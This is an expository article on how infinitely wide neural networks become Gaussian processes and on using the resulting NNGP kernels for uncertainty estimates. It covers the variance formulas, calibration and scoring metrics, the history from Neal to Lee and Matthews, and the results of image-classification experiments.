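# Gaussian process limits of infinitely wide neural networks as a source of uncertainty estimates

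## Gaussian processes and the variance of a prediction

A neural network is a function whose many adjustable numbers, its weights, are learned from labelled examples. Given a new input, an ordinary network returns a prediction but no estimate of how far off it may be. A Gaussian process, an older tool from statistics, returns both a prediction and a variance, using a short formula. A network with random weights becomes a Gaussian process as its layers grow infinitely wide, as Lee, Bahri and colleagues showed for deep networks in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017). This offers a way to get a variance from a network without training it or sampling from it. Researchers have since studied how good these variances are and how to compute them efficiently.

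### What an uncertainty estimate is for

People usually want an uncertainty estimate so that they can decide how to handle doubtful cases. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives the example of a post office that sorts letters by zip code. If the machine that reads the zip codes also gives an uncertainty for each reading, the office can let it sort the clear letters and pass the rest to a clerk.

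The last step of a classification network, the softmax, turns raw scores into a positive probability for each class, with the probabilities adding up to one. Gal and Ghahramani warn against using the largest of these as the confidence. The scores are a fitted curve that is unconstrained away from the training examples, so an input unlike any of them can get an extreme score and a probability close to 1.

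A prediction can be uncertain because the data are random (*aleatory*, or aleatoric, uncertainty) or because the predictor lacks information (*epistemic* uncertainty). More information would remove epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts tossing a coin with guessing whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give even odds in both cases, but could look up the word in a dictionary. In a classification problem, aleatory uncertainty is high where the classes overlap, and epistemic uncertainty is high where training examples are scarce. The distinction matters when a system can decline to answer or when someone can collect more data. A system that must answer every question may not need it.

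The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is less sharp than these definitions suggest. Measuring an extra feature of each input can separate two classes that overlapped before, so aleatory uncertainty is irreducible only for a fixed description of the inputs. Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from. Young (2026) gives an example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. All the training examples come from a region A, where the labels are fair coin flips, while the label in another region B equals a hidden bit. No amount of data from A gives any information about the bit, but a single example from B reveals it. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) reviews a continuing dispute over whether the two-way split is worth keeping at all. For Gaussian process regression, at least, the split is easy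 to write down.

### The usual methods and their cost

The methods in common use all produce several predictions for the same input and measure the spread. A *deep ensemble* does this with several copies of one network, each trained from a different random start. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five copies. For numerical targets each copy m outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², and with M copies the variance of the ensemble is

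(1/M) Σₘ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ∗²

where μ∗ is the average of the means. This equals the average of the σₘ², which stands in for the noise, plus the variance of the μₘ, which measures disagreement. The hope is that the copies agree near the training data, which pin them down, and disagree elsewhere. Young doubts that the disagreement tracks epistemic uncertainty: in a model that fits its training data exactly, it is noise left over from the random starts, at a scale that the training settings fix.

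*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one network, which can be any network already trained with dropout. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on at prediction time, run the same input through the network many times with different units off, and use the variance of the outputs plus a constant for the noise as the variance of the prediction.

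A *Bayesian neural network* starts from a prior distribution over the weights, updates it on the training data to get a posterior distribution, and averages predictions over that posterior. No formula gives this average for a finite network of realistic size, so practitioners sample sets of weights. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used hundreds of TPU chips to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that converges to the true posterior, in a space of millions of dimensions. Variational methods use less computation by fitting a simple distribution to the posterior and sampling from that.

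*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, compares the computation each method needs. A five-member ensemble needs five training runs, five stored models and five evaluations per prediction. Dropout needs one training run, one stored model and twenty evaluations, and a method based on Gaussian processes needs one of each. The repeated evaluations also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Under idealised sampling, an estimate from S samples has a relative error of about 1/√(2(S − 1)), which is 16% for twenty dropout passes and 35% for five ensemble members.

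These multipliers do not translate directly into hours. In *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025), a study of models of the forces between atoms, a five-network ensemble took 1.3 hours to train on the larger dataset, while two variational Bayesian networks took 0.9 and 1.2 hours. The ensemble predicted the test set in 0.03 seconds, while the Bayesian networks, with 20 weight samples each, took 0.64 and 0.71 seconds. The extra computation is sometimes worthwhile. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026), a member of a sampled Bayesian ensemble took 8 to 12 times as long as a member of a plain one on two small datasets. On one of these datasets, a single Bayesian member gave better predictive probabilities than a plain ensemble of 8,000 networks.

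### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process needs no samples, because the average over functions can be computed exactly. The standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), defines a Gaussian process as a set of random variables in which every finite subset is jointly Gaussian. The random variables are the values f(x) of an unknown function at every possible input x. For any ten inputs, the process gives a ten-dimensional Gaussian distribution over the ten values.

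The mean at each input, which people usually set to zero, and the covariance between the values at any two inputs fully specify the process. The function k(x, x′) that gives this covariance is the *kernel*. The textbook's chapter *Regression* uses the squared exponential kernel, exp(−½|x − x′|²), as its running example. This kernel is close to 1 for nearby inputs and close to 0 for distant ones, so using it means assuming that the function is smooth and changes appreciably over distances of about one unit.

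Now suppose that there are n training inputs X with labels y, and that each label is the function's value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance s². Write K for the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k(x, X) for the row of kernel values between a new input x and the training inputs, k(X, x) for the same values as a column, and I for the identity matrix. The labels and f(x) are jointly Gaussian. Conditioning on the labels gives another Gaussian, the posterior, with

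mean = k(x, X)(K + s²I)⁻¹y

variance = k(x, x) − k(x, X)(K + s²I)⁻¹k(X, x)

The mean is a weighted sum of the training labels. The row k(x, X) gives more weight to examples that resemble x, and the inverse matrix corrects for noise and redundancy, so two nearly identical examples share the weight that one alone would have had. In the variance, k(x, x) is the prior variance, the uncertainty about f(x) before any data. The term after the minus sign is the reduction due to the data. It is never negative, and it vanishes far from all training inputs, where the variance returns to its prior value. Hüllermeier and Waegeman identify s² with aleatory uncertainty and the remaining variance with epistemic uncertainty. The variance of a new noisy label is the sum of the two.

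For n training examples, the textbook's algorithm factorises the matrix K + s²I once, in n³/6 operations, and then uses about n²/2 operations to compute the variance for each test input. It needs no sampling or repeated training runs, but doubling the training set multiplies the number of operations in the factorisation by eight. With 44,484 training examples from a robot arm, Rasmussen and Williams resorted to an approximation that uses a subset of 4,096.

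### An example with one training point

With a single training example, the matrix is just a number. Suppose the prior variance is 1 everywhere and the noise variance is 0.1, so K + s² = 1.1. A test input whose covariance with the training input is 0.9 has variance 1 − 0.9²/1.1 = 0.26. A test input with covariance 0.1 has variance 1 − 0.1²/1.1 = 0.99, almost the prior value. Under the squared exponential kernel, these two test inputs are about 0.46 and 2.15 units from the training input. Their predicted means are 0.9/1.1 and 0.1/1.1 times the label.

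| Covariance with the training input | Mean if the label is 1 | Mean if the label is 3 | Variance in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 2.45 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.99 |

Changing the label changes the means but not the variances. We can write f(x) as wy plus a remainder, where y is the label and w is chosen so that the remainder f(x) − wy has zero covariance with y. For the nearer test input this requires 0.9 − 1.1w = 0, or w = 0.82. Jointly Gaussian quantities with zero covariance are independent, so the remainder has variance 0.26 whatever the value of y. Once y is known, wy is a constant, so this is also the variance of f(x). The same argument works for any number of training examples.

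Two neighbouring training examples with contradictory labels therefore reduce the variance around them exactly as much as two that agree. A label of 5, nearly five standard deviations from the prior mean, also leaves the variance at 0.26. The variance measures how well the training inputs cover the neighbourhood of x, with closeness defined by the kernel, but it doesn't measure whether the kernel suits the data.

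Repeatedly observing the label at the same training input also has a limited effect. The noise averages out, but the variance at the nearer test input falls only from 0.26 towards 0.19. Reducing it further requires an example at a different input, which is a mild form of Young's point about where the data come from.

### How labels reach the variance

Labels affect the variance by one route, the choice of kernel settings. The squared exponential kernel has a length-scale, which sets how quickly the function varies, and a signal variance, which sets its overall size; the noise variance s² is a further setting. Practitioners commonly choose all three by maximising the log marginal likelihood, the log of the probability density that the model assigns to the training labels:

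−½ yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y − ½ log|K + s²I| − (n/2) log 2π

Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, interprets this as a trade-off between fit to the data and a penalty on complexity. The labels appear only in the fit term. In the one-point example, with the noise variance fixed at 0.1 and the correlation with the nearer test input at 0.9, the best signal variance by this criterion is the squared label minus the noise variance. A label of 1 then gives a variance of 0.24 at that test input, and a label of 2 gives 0.82.

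Settings such as the length-scale strongly affect both the predictive variance and its split between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. Rasmussen and Williams generate data with a length-scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then refit the same data with the wrong length-scale. At a length-scale of 0.3, the fitted noise drops to 0.00005 and the error bars grow rapidly away from each data point. At 3, the fitted noise rises to 0.89, and the model treats most of the variation as noise.

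In that example the marginal likelihood is clearly higher for the correct settings, but it can only test a kernel where there are data. Young describes two kernels that are identical in the region of the training inputs but differ in amplitude outside it. Labels from inside the region cannot distinguish the two kernels, so the choice of kernel determines the variance outside it.

### Measuring the quality of an uncertainty estimate

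The formulas above are exact for numerical labels with Gaussian noise. For class labels, one must either approximate the posterior or regress on the classes as numbers and then convert the result into a confidence. Either way, the estimates need testing. No one can observe the true uncertainty of a single prediction, so the tests compare the stated uncertainties of many predictions with the actual outcomes.

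A classifier is *calibrated* if 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. To compute the *expected calibration error*, one sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. A bin of 200 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.9, of which 150 are right, has a gap of 0.15. *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses ten bins to plot confidence against accuracy. Zero is the best value for the error, but a classifier that outputs 50% every time on two equally common classes also reaches it, without being useful.

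Proper scoring rules close that loophole. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast does better, on average, than the true probabilities. One example, the *Brier score*, sums the squared differences between each class's predicted probability and its outcome (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others). Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 score 0.14 if the 0.7 class is correct and 1.14 if the 0.2 class is. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues divide the sum by the number of classes. Adlam and colleagues evidently do not, since some of their scores on a ten-class problem exceed 1. The two sets of figures are therefore not directly comparable.

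The *negative log-likelihood* is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, which gives 0.36 and 1.61 in the same two cases. It has no upper bound, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. For a Gaussian prediction with mean μ and variance σ² (noise included), it is ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²). For a given error, this is smallest when σ² equals the squared error, so it penalizes error bars that are too wide as well as those that are too narrow. Lower is better for both scores.

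The post office's own measure is the accuracy on the test cases that remain after the most uncertain fraction is discarded. Suppose the machine misreads 100 letters in 1,000 and the clerk takes the 200 most uncertain. If 60 of the misread letters are among them, accuracy on the remaining 800 is 95%. If the clerk took 200 letters at random instead, it would stay near 90%. This measure depends only on how the variances rank the cases, so multiplying every variance by a hundred would leave it unchanged but make the negative log-likelihood much worse. Variances that work well for choosing the clerk's letters can therefore still be useless as error bars.

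## 1994 to 2018: how a random network becomes a Gaussian process

The formulas for the mean and the variance work with any kernel, including the commonly used squared exponential. Wide neural networks have their own kernel, which Radford Neal discovered in his 1994 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto while studying priors for Bayesian neural networks. People write such a prior as a distribution over weights, but they have no beliefs about the value of a single weight. What matters is the distribution over functions that the random weights produce, and Neal worked out what it becomes when the network has very many units.

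An infinitely large network would overfit if one picked the single set of weights that fits the data best. A Bayesian averages over the posterior instead. Williams argued in *Computing with infinite networks* (1997) that a Bayesian should therefore choose a network's size based on beliefs about the problem, not the number of training examples.

### One hidden layer

Take a network with d input numbers, one hidden layer of N units, and one output. Hidden unit j computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, its *bias*:

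zⱼ(x) = bⱼ + Σₖ Wⱼₖxₖ

It then applies a fixed nonlinear function φ. Common choices are tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the results:

f(x) = c + Σⱼ Vⱼφ(zⱼ(x))

All the weights and biases are independent random variables with mean zero. Each bias has variance β, each input weight Wⱼₖ has variance α/d, and each output weight Vⱼ has variance α/N.

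For a fixed input x, the output is a bias plus N random terms. The terms are independent, because no two hidden units share a weight, and they all have the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, their sum approaches a Gaussian as N grows, whatever that distribution is, as long as its variance is finite. The variance of the output weights is divided by N, so each term has variance (α/N)E[φ(z)²], where E denotes an average over the random weights, and the N terms together have variance αE[φ(z)²] at any width. If the weight variance stayed constant instead, the variance of the output would grow without limit.

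In a Gaussian process, the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. When a random network receives ten inputs, each hidden unit contributes a list of ten numbers to the outputs. The numbers within a list depend on one another because the same weights produced them, but the lists from different units are independent. The multivariate central limit theorem therefore applies to the sum of the lists, and the ten outputs become jointly Gaussian as the number of hidden units grows. The same argument holds for any finite set of inputs, so the random function becomes a Gaussian process.

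The mean of this process is zero, because the weights and biases have mean zero. Its kernel is

K₁(x, x′) = β + αE[φ(z(x))φ(z(x′))]

where z is the weighted sum at any one hidden unit. Products of terms from different units average to zero, because their output weights are independent.

A classifier usually has one output per class. Any two outputs have zero covariance because each has its own output weights, and in the limit they are jointly Gaussian. They are therefore independent, as Lee and colleagues point out, even though they use the same hidden units. All the classes have the same kernel, so if a model regresses on the class labels as numbers, with the same noise variance for each class, the predictive variance at a given input is the same for every class.

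### Kernels in closed form

Neal's argument establishes that the limit exists, but to make a prediction one also needs the value of E[φ(z(x))φ(z(x′))]. If the input weights and biases are Gaussian, then z(x) and z(x′) are jointly Gaussian at any width, with mean zero and covariance

K₀(x, x′) = β + αx·x′/d

The average is then a two-dimensional Gaussian integral. Williams solved it for two kinds of hidden unit. When φ is the error function, an S-shaped curve much like tanh, the average is

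(2/π) arcsin[ 2K₀(x, x′) / √((1 + 2K₀(x, x))(1 + 2K₀(x′, x′))) ]

For inputs far from the origin, this is approximately 1 − 2θ/π, where θ is the angle between the inputs in radians. The value falls from 1 for inputs in the same direction to −1 for inputs in opposite directions, because opposite inputs lie on opposite sides of nearly every S-curve. Unlike the squared exponential, this kernel depends on where the two inputs are, not just on the difference between them.

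The other kind of unit responds with a Gaussian bump around a randomly placed centre. Its kernel is a squared exponential multiplied by factors that decay away from the origin. As the centres spread over a wider region, the decay weakens, and in the limit only the ordinary squared exponential remains. Reaching that limit exactly would require output weights with infinite variance, and the central limit theorem would then no longer apply.

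With these formulas, a prediction from an infinite network needs only the matrix computations of ordinary Gaussian process regression. The alternative at the time was to sample the weights of a large finite network, with no guarantee that the sampler had run long enough. Williams observed that an infinite network may therefore be easier to compute with than a finite one. In his tests on data drawn from the Gaussian process itself, finite networks with a single input usually needed hundreds of hidden units to predict as well as the process, though ten were sometimes enough.

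In 2009 Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, solved the integral for the ReLU. They wanted kernels for support vector machines, which are classifiers that use a kernel but give no variance. Suppose that u and v are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variance 1 and correlation cos θ. Then

E[φ(u)φ(v)] = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/2π

This formula has a short derivation. For Gaussian variables, the rate at which E[φ(u)φ(v)] changes with the correlation equals E[φ′(u)φ′(v)], where φ′ is the slope of φ. The slope of a ReLU is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so this average is the probability that u and v are both positive. That probability is (π − θ)/2π, which is a quarter when u and v are independent and a half when they are equal. At correlation −1, u and v are never both positive, so E[φ(u)φ(v)] is zero. Integrating the probability over the correlation, starting from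 −1, gives the formula.

Doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output, so for variances other than 1 we multiply the unit-variance result by both standard deviations. Cho and Saul call the resulting functions *arc-cosine kernels* because θ is the arc cosine of the correlation.

### Several layers

Neal had suggested that deeper networks might have a similar limit. Lee and colleagues derived it by working through the network one layer at a time. Suppose that the weighted sums entering layer l are independent Gaussian processes, one per unit, with kernel Kₗ₋₁. Each unit applies φ to its sum. A unit in the next layer, or an output, adds up the results with random weights of variance α/N and a random bias. This is again a sum of independent terms with the same distribution, so the one-layer argument applies, and the new sums are Gaussian processes with kernel

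Kₗ(x, x′) = β + αE[φ(u)φ(v)]

Here u and v are the values of the previous process at x and x′. They are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and two variances and one covariance fully specify such a pair:

Kₗ₋₁(x, x), Kₗ₋₁(x′, x′) and Kₗ₋₁(x, x′)

No other input affects the average, and neither does anything else about the earlier layers. One can therefore start from K₀ and update three numbers per layer for each pair of inputs, without ever drawing a weight. The result after the last hidden layer is the *NNGP kernel*, short for neural network Gaussian process. For a ReLU network, each step is

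Kₗ(x, x′) = β + (α/2π) √(Kₗ₋₁(x, x)Kₗ₋₁(x′, x′)) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

where cos θ is the correlation from the previous step, Kₗ₋₁(x, x′)/√(Kₗ₋₁(x, x)Kₗ₋₁(x′, x′)). When no closed form exists for φ, Lee and colleagues compute the integral numerically.

The kernel of a fully connected network, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer, is computed recursively, starting from the dot products between inputs. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves these dot products unchanged, so the kernel contains no information about which pixels are neighbours.

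Cho and Saul had already published the ReLU recursion without biases, but their justification was wrong. A kernel is a dot product between feature vectors Φ(x) and Φ(x′), and Cho and Saul obtained deeper kernels by applying Φ repeatedly, as in Φ(Φ(x)). In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Matthews, Rowland and colleagues object that Φ accepts vectors of the input's length but returns vectors that may be infinitely long, so it cannot take its own output as input. The formula is still correct, because the integral Cho and Saul solved also appears at each layer of a random network.

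### What depth does to the kernel

Take a ReLU network with weight variance α = 2 and no biases (β = 0), and two orthogonal inputs whose squared norms both equal d. Then K₀(x, x) = 2 and K₀(x, x′) = 0. The angle is 90 degrees, or π/2, so

K₁(x, x′) = (2/2π) × 2 × (1 + 0) = 2/π = 0.64

For an input paired with itself, the angle is zero, so K₁(x, x) = (2/2π) × 2 × π = 2, the same as before. The correlation after one hidden layer is therefore 0.64/2 = 0.32, which corresponds to an angle of 71 degrees, or 1.247 radians. The correlation is (0.948 + 1.895 × 0.318)/π = 0.49 after two hidden layers and 0.60 after three.

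The correlation also determines how much a training example at one input reduces the variance at the other. If the label at x has no noise, the posterior variance at x′ is the prior variance there multiplied by 1 minus the squared correlation.

| Hidden layers | Angle | Correlation | Prior variance left at x′ after one example at x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a linear model) | 90° | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 71° | 0.32 | 90% |
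| 2 | 60° | 0.49 | 76% |
| 3 | 53° | 0.60 | 63% |
| 10 | 29° | 0.87 | 24% |

With ten hidden layers, one example removes three quarters of the variance at an input x′ orthogonal to it. The variance is lower than with one layer only because the network is deeper, since the example provides no more information about x′.

The correlation rises because ReLU outputs are never negative, so the hidden features of any two inputs tend to overlap. With α = 2 and β = 0, one can rewrite the step as

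new correlation = cos θ + (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π

The added term is positive for every angle above zero, so the correlation increases at every layer. For small angles the term is about θ³/(3π), so the increases shrink as the correlation approaches 1. Biases raise the correlation further because they add the same β to the covariance as to the variances.

The ReLU halves the average square of its input, so in a ReLU network without biases, each layer multiplies the variance K(x, x) by α/2. The variance therefore shrinks towards zero with depth when α is below 2 and grows without limit when α is above 2. With biases and α below 2, it settles at β/(1 − α/2). In every case, the correlation between the network's values at any two inputs tends to 1 with depth.

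Tanh networks can also make similar inputs less correlated with depth. Lee and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies of how signals travel through random networks, describe two phases. In the *ordered* phase, the random biases dominate. Every input receives the same biases, so the correlations between inputs tend to 1 as layers are added. In the *chaotic* phase, the random weights dominate, and even similar inputs drift apart until every pair of different inputs has the same correlation, below 1.

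The phase depends on what happens to two nearly identical inputs. By the derivative rule used above for the ReLU, each layer multiplies the small gap between their correlation and 1 by about αE[φ′(z)²]. The inputs merge if this factor is below 1 and separate if it is above 1. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and smaller everywhere else, so with no biases the boundary lies at α = 1. Larger biases push z into the flat parts of the curve, so the weight variance must be larger to reach the boundary.

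Both extremes make the predictive variance useless for deciding which letters the post office should give to the clerk. In the ordered limit all kernel values are equal, so a single noiseless example reduces the variance to zero everywhere. In the chaotic limit a new input has the same covariance with every training input, however close it lies to them, so all new inputs get the same variance.

Away from the boundary, the kernel converges exponentially to its limit as depth increases. Only the remaining difference from that limit contains information about the inputs, and it eventually becomes too small for the computer's numerical precision. Convergence is much slower on the boundary, so deep kernels remain usable there, and Lee and colleagues got their best accuracy near it.

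### Letting all the layers grow together

The layer-by-layer derivation relies on the units in each layer being independent, but in a finite network with two or more hidden layers they are not. All the units in the second hidden layer receive the same outputs from the first, so if those outputs happen to be large, every unit in the second layer has a large variance. The units are uncorrelated but still dependent, so the ordinary central limit theorem does not apply.

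Lee and colleagues avoid the difficulty by taking the layer widths to infinity one at a time. The first layer is already infinitely wide when the second starts to grow, so the dependence has vanished. Real networks are not widened in this order, and their layers often have similar widths.

For Gaussian weights, Lee and colleagues also give an argument that does not depend on the order in which the layers widen. Given the outputs of the last hidden layer, f(x) is exactly Gaussian at any width, because it is a sum of Gaussian weights with known multipliers. Its variance is β plus α times the average of φ(z)² over the hidden units. This average differs from one random network to the next, so the output of a finite network is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. As the layers widen, the average converges to a fixed value, and the distribution of the output becomes a single Gaussian.

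For ReLU networks without biases, one can calculate the mixture's excess kurtosis, a standard measure of how far a distribution is from a Gaussian. It is zero for a Gaussian and positive for distributions with heavier tails. With L hidden layers of N units each, it equals 3(1 + 5/N)ᴸ − 3, which gives 0.3 for one layer of 50 units, 1.0 for three layers of 50, and 0.05 for three layers of 1,000. Deeper networks therefore need more width to come equally close to the limit.

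Matthews and colleagues proved the limit with all layers growing at the same time. The units in a layer are dependent but *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. A central limit theorem from 1958 covers exchangeable variables under certain conditions on their moments, and most of the proof consists of checking those conditions layer by layer. An earlier version of the proof required ReLU units and particular growth rates for the layers, but the final version lets each layer grow at its own rate.

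They also measured how far finite networks are from the limit. They passed ten random inputs through 2,000 random ReLU networks, drew 2,000 samples from the corresponding Gaussian process, and computed a statistical distance between the two sets of samples. The distance shrank as the networks became wider and, at equal width, was larger for deeper networks, in line with the kurtosis formula.

### The conditions of the theorem

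The theorem of Matthews and colleagues requires the following:

- The weights and biases are independent and Gaussian, and the variance of the weights into a layer is inversely proportional to the width of the layer before it.
- The number of layers stays fixed while every hidden layer grows.
- φ is continuous and never exceeds some straight-line bound, |φ(u)| ≤ c + m|u|. The ReLU, tanh and most other common choices satisfy this, but an exponential does not.
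- The inputs form a fixed list, which may be infinite but must be countable.

Since the inputs are fixed while the width grows, the theorem does not establish how wide a network must be for a given number of training examples.

Nobody knows the right weight variance in advance, so a careful Bayesian might give it a probability distribution too, and accidentally break the independence condition. All the weights in a layer then depend on one shared random number, and Williams notes that the central limit theorem fails at any width. The limit becomes a mixture of Gaussian processes, one for each value of the weight variance. Labels can change the probabilities in this mixture and so directly affect the predictive variance, which they cannot do in a single Gaussian process. In practice, one can fix α and β, choose them by marginal likelihood, or sample only them and treat the weights exactly.

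Later work extended the result to other networks, including convolutional and attention networks (Fortuin, 2021, *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*). Weights with infinite variance lead instead to stable processes, a family of random functions with much heavier tails.

### Finite Bayesian networks compared with the limit

The theorem describes a network before it has seen any data, so the Gaussian process is the limit of the network's prior. Fortuin reports that, under mild conditions, the exact Bayesian posterior also converges to the Gaussian process posterior. For a given dataset and a sufficiently wide network, the variance formula with the NNGP kernel therefore approximates the variance one would get by sampling the network's weights from their true posterior.

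Matthews and colleagues tested how closely a Gaussian process approximates networks of modest width. They used networks with three hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, typical of the smaller Bayesian networks in the literature, and sampled the weights with computationally intensive methods that converge to the true posterior. On five of six datasets, the networks' predictions closely matched those of the Gaussian process. In one case, with 100 training examples and one input variable, drawing two million samples for the network took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took seconds.

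The exception was a dataset on the water resistance of yacht hulls, with six input variables and 100 training examples, where the finite network assigned clearly higher probabilities to the test labels. It did so even though both models used the noise, weight and bias variances that maximised the marginal likelihood of the Gaussian process.

Five matches out of six is encouraging, but none of the datasets had more than 100 training examples, and two had only three or four. With so little data, the prior largely determines the predictions, so two models with similar priors are likely to agree. The yacht data had more input variables than any of the others, and Matthews and colleagues warn against extrapolating to larger problems. They conclude that some published experiments with Bayesian networks would probably have given much the same results with a Gaussian process, and they recommend the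 comparison as a routine check.

Most practitioners train one network by gradient descent instead of sampling from a posterior, a case the theorem does not cover. Lee and colleagues found that the accuracy of networks trained this way approached that of the Gaussian process as the width increased, but they left open whether gradient descent approximates Bayesian inference.

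## 2017 to 2018: the first predictive variances, and what they cost

Lee and colleagues tested their deep kernels on two standard sets of labelled images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Their largest runs used 50,000 training images from MNIST and 45,000 from CIFAR-10. They used further images to choose the settings and 10,000 from each set for the final test.

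### Class labels as numbers

Lee and colleagues treated classification as regression. They gave each image ten target values, 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for each of the others, then ran one regression per class and predicted the class with the highest mean. All ten regressions share the same kernel matrix, so it needs to be factorised only once.

The ten labels of each training image add up to zero. The ten means for a new image do too, because each mean applies the same weights to the training labels for its class. Adding 0.1 to each mean gives ten numbers that total one, like probabilities. If the image has little covariance with any training image, all ten are close to 0.1. But these numbers can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and a user must still combine them with the variance to get a confidence.

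For classification with a softmax, unlike regression, the posterior has no exact formula. The usual remedy is the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the posterior's most probable point. The same problem arises for infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent. According to *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026), their predictions have a known distribution when training minimises squared error, but general losses require an approximation.

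### Accuracy

For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained fully connected networks on the same numerical labels with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. They ran about 250 random trials for each combination of training-set size, depth, width and nonlinearity. For the Gaussian process, they tried 900 pairs of weight and bias variance at each depth. For both, they kept the settings that did best on the validation images.

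| Training images | Network, ReLU | Process, ReLU | Network, tanh | Process, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 | 92.52% | 92.79% | 92.54% | 92.66% |
| MNIST, 50,000 | 98.64% | 98.75% | 98.57% | 98.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 32.25% | 36.08% | 33.78% | 37.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 45,000 | 53.13% | 55.66% | 50.34% | 55.58% |

With 50,000 MNIST training images and ReLU units, the Gaussian process classified 11 more test images correctly than the best network, a difference of about one standard error for a test set of 10,000. On CIFAR-10 it classified 253 more correctly, too many to be chance. Across nine training-set sizes and two nonlinearities, the process was more accurate in all 18 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and in 13 of 18 on MNIST.

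However, fully connected networks are a weak baseline for photographs. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), a broader study by several of the same researchers, also found that kernels beat fully connected networks but lose to convolutional ones, which use the positions of pixels. The kernels' advantage over fully connected networks also depends on how the networks are trained. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) lists CIFAR-10 results with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as flipped or cropped ones. With augmentation, fully connected networks reach 65.3% to 69.4% accuracy, depending on the training settings, and the matching kernel reaches 64.1%.

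### Do the variances predict the errors?

To test the variances, Lee and colleagues used a Gaussian process with three hidden layers, a weight variance of 2.0 and a bias variance of 0.2. They sorted the test images by predicted squared error and divided them into groups of 100. The average predicted error of each group was highly correlated with its average actual error.

Lee and colleagues had scaled all images to the same norm, so every image had the same prior variance, and they had set the label noise to almost zero. The differences in predicted error therefore came only from the covariances with the training images. The Gaussian process made larger errors on images that the training set covered poorly. A post office could rank letters by predicted error to choose which ones a clerk should read.

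The averaging makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single images. Suppose the predicted error has a correlation of 0.2 with the actual error of single images, and so explains 4% of its variance. Averaging over 100 images with similar predictions keeps that 4% but divides the other 96% by 100, which raises the correlation between group averages to about 0.9. The clerk handles single letters, so the relevant correlation is 0.2.

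The correlation also does not depend on the scale of the variances, and choosing the settings by accuracy does not fix the scale either. If a noise-free kernel is multiplied by a constant, the constant multiplies every variance but cancels in the formula for the mean, so the predictions and the accuracy stay the same. *Neural Tangents* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) used the marginal likelihood, which does depend on the scale, to choose the depth of its infinite networks.

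The errors in this test are squared distances from 0.9 and −0.1, so the plot does not show whether class probabilities are calibrated. It also gives no information about unfamiliar data, because the test images came from the same collections as the training images. Researchers tested both in 2020. Lee and colleagues did not run the same test on an ensemble or dropout, so it is unclear whether the ranking was better than existing methods could provide.

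### Depth alone lowers the variance

In the earlier example with two orthogonal inputs, a label at one input reduces the variance at the other more in deeper networks, whether or not the label is noisy. With a noise variance of 0.1, the variance at the other input falls from 2 to 2 − 0.64²/2.1 = 1.81 with one hidden layer, and to 2 − 1.21²/2.1 = 1.30 with three hidden layers.

This matters in practice because the most accurate depth can vary widely. With ReLU units on MNIST, the most accurate process had 100 hidden layers for 100 training images, 20 for 1,000 images and one for 50,000. Someone who picks the depth for accuracy gets whatever variances come with it.

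### The cost, step by step

The first step is to compute the kernel, which requires the average E[φ(u)φ(v)] at each layer for every pair of images. When this average has no closed form, Lee and colleagues approximated it by a sum over a grid of 501 × 501 points. Computing a separate sum for each of 1.25 billion pairs would be extremely slow, but when all images have the same norm, the average depends only on the variance and the correlation. Lee and colleagues therefore computed it once for each combination of 501 variances and 500 correlations, stored the results in a table, and interpolated between the entries. This replaced 1.25 billion sums per layer with about 250,000 sums in total. The table took 440 to 460 seconds to compute on six processors, and they used it for all the experiments.

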